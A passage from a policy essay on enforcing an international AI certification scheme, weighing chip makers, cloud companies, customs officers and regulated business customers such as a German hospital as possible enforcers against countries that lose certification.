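Chip makers and cloud companies come closest. There are few of them, developers cannot easily do without them, and governments already control some chip exports. These companies could put heavy pressure on a country that imports its computing power, but much less on one that makes its own chips or has already filled its data centres. If the United States lost its certificate, it would also have to tell its own companies, including the chip maker Nvidia, to act against American industry.

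Customs officers would struggle to fill this role. They can turn away a shipment of chips, but they couldn't tell from inspecting a pump whether a factory had designed it using a foreign model over the internet. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to change to address this.

Business customers might do better. A German hospital knows which AI service it pays for, and its regulator could require it to check whether the developer's home country had a certificate. If the country lost its certificate, the hospital could demand stronger evidence of safety or switch to another supplier. This would copy what banks do, including the risk of overreaction. A cautious hospital might drop a careful developer because of the failings of the developer's government. The approach would work only if regulators imposed this duty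 on enough customers for the developer's government to notice the lost sales.
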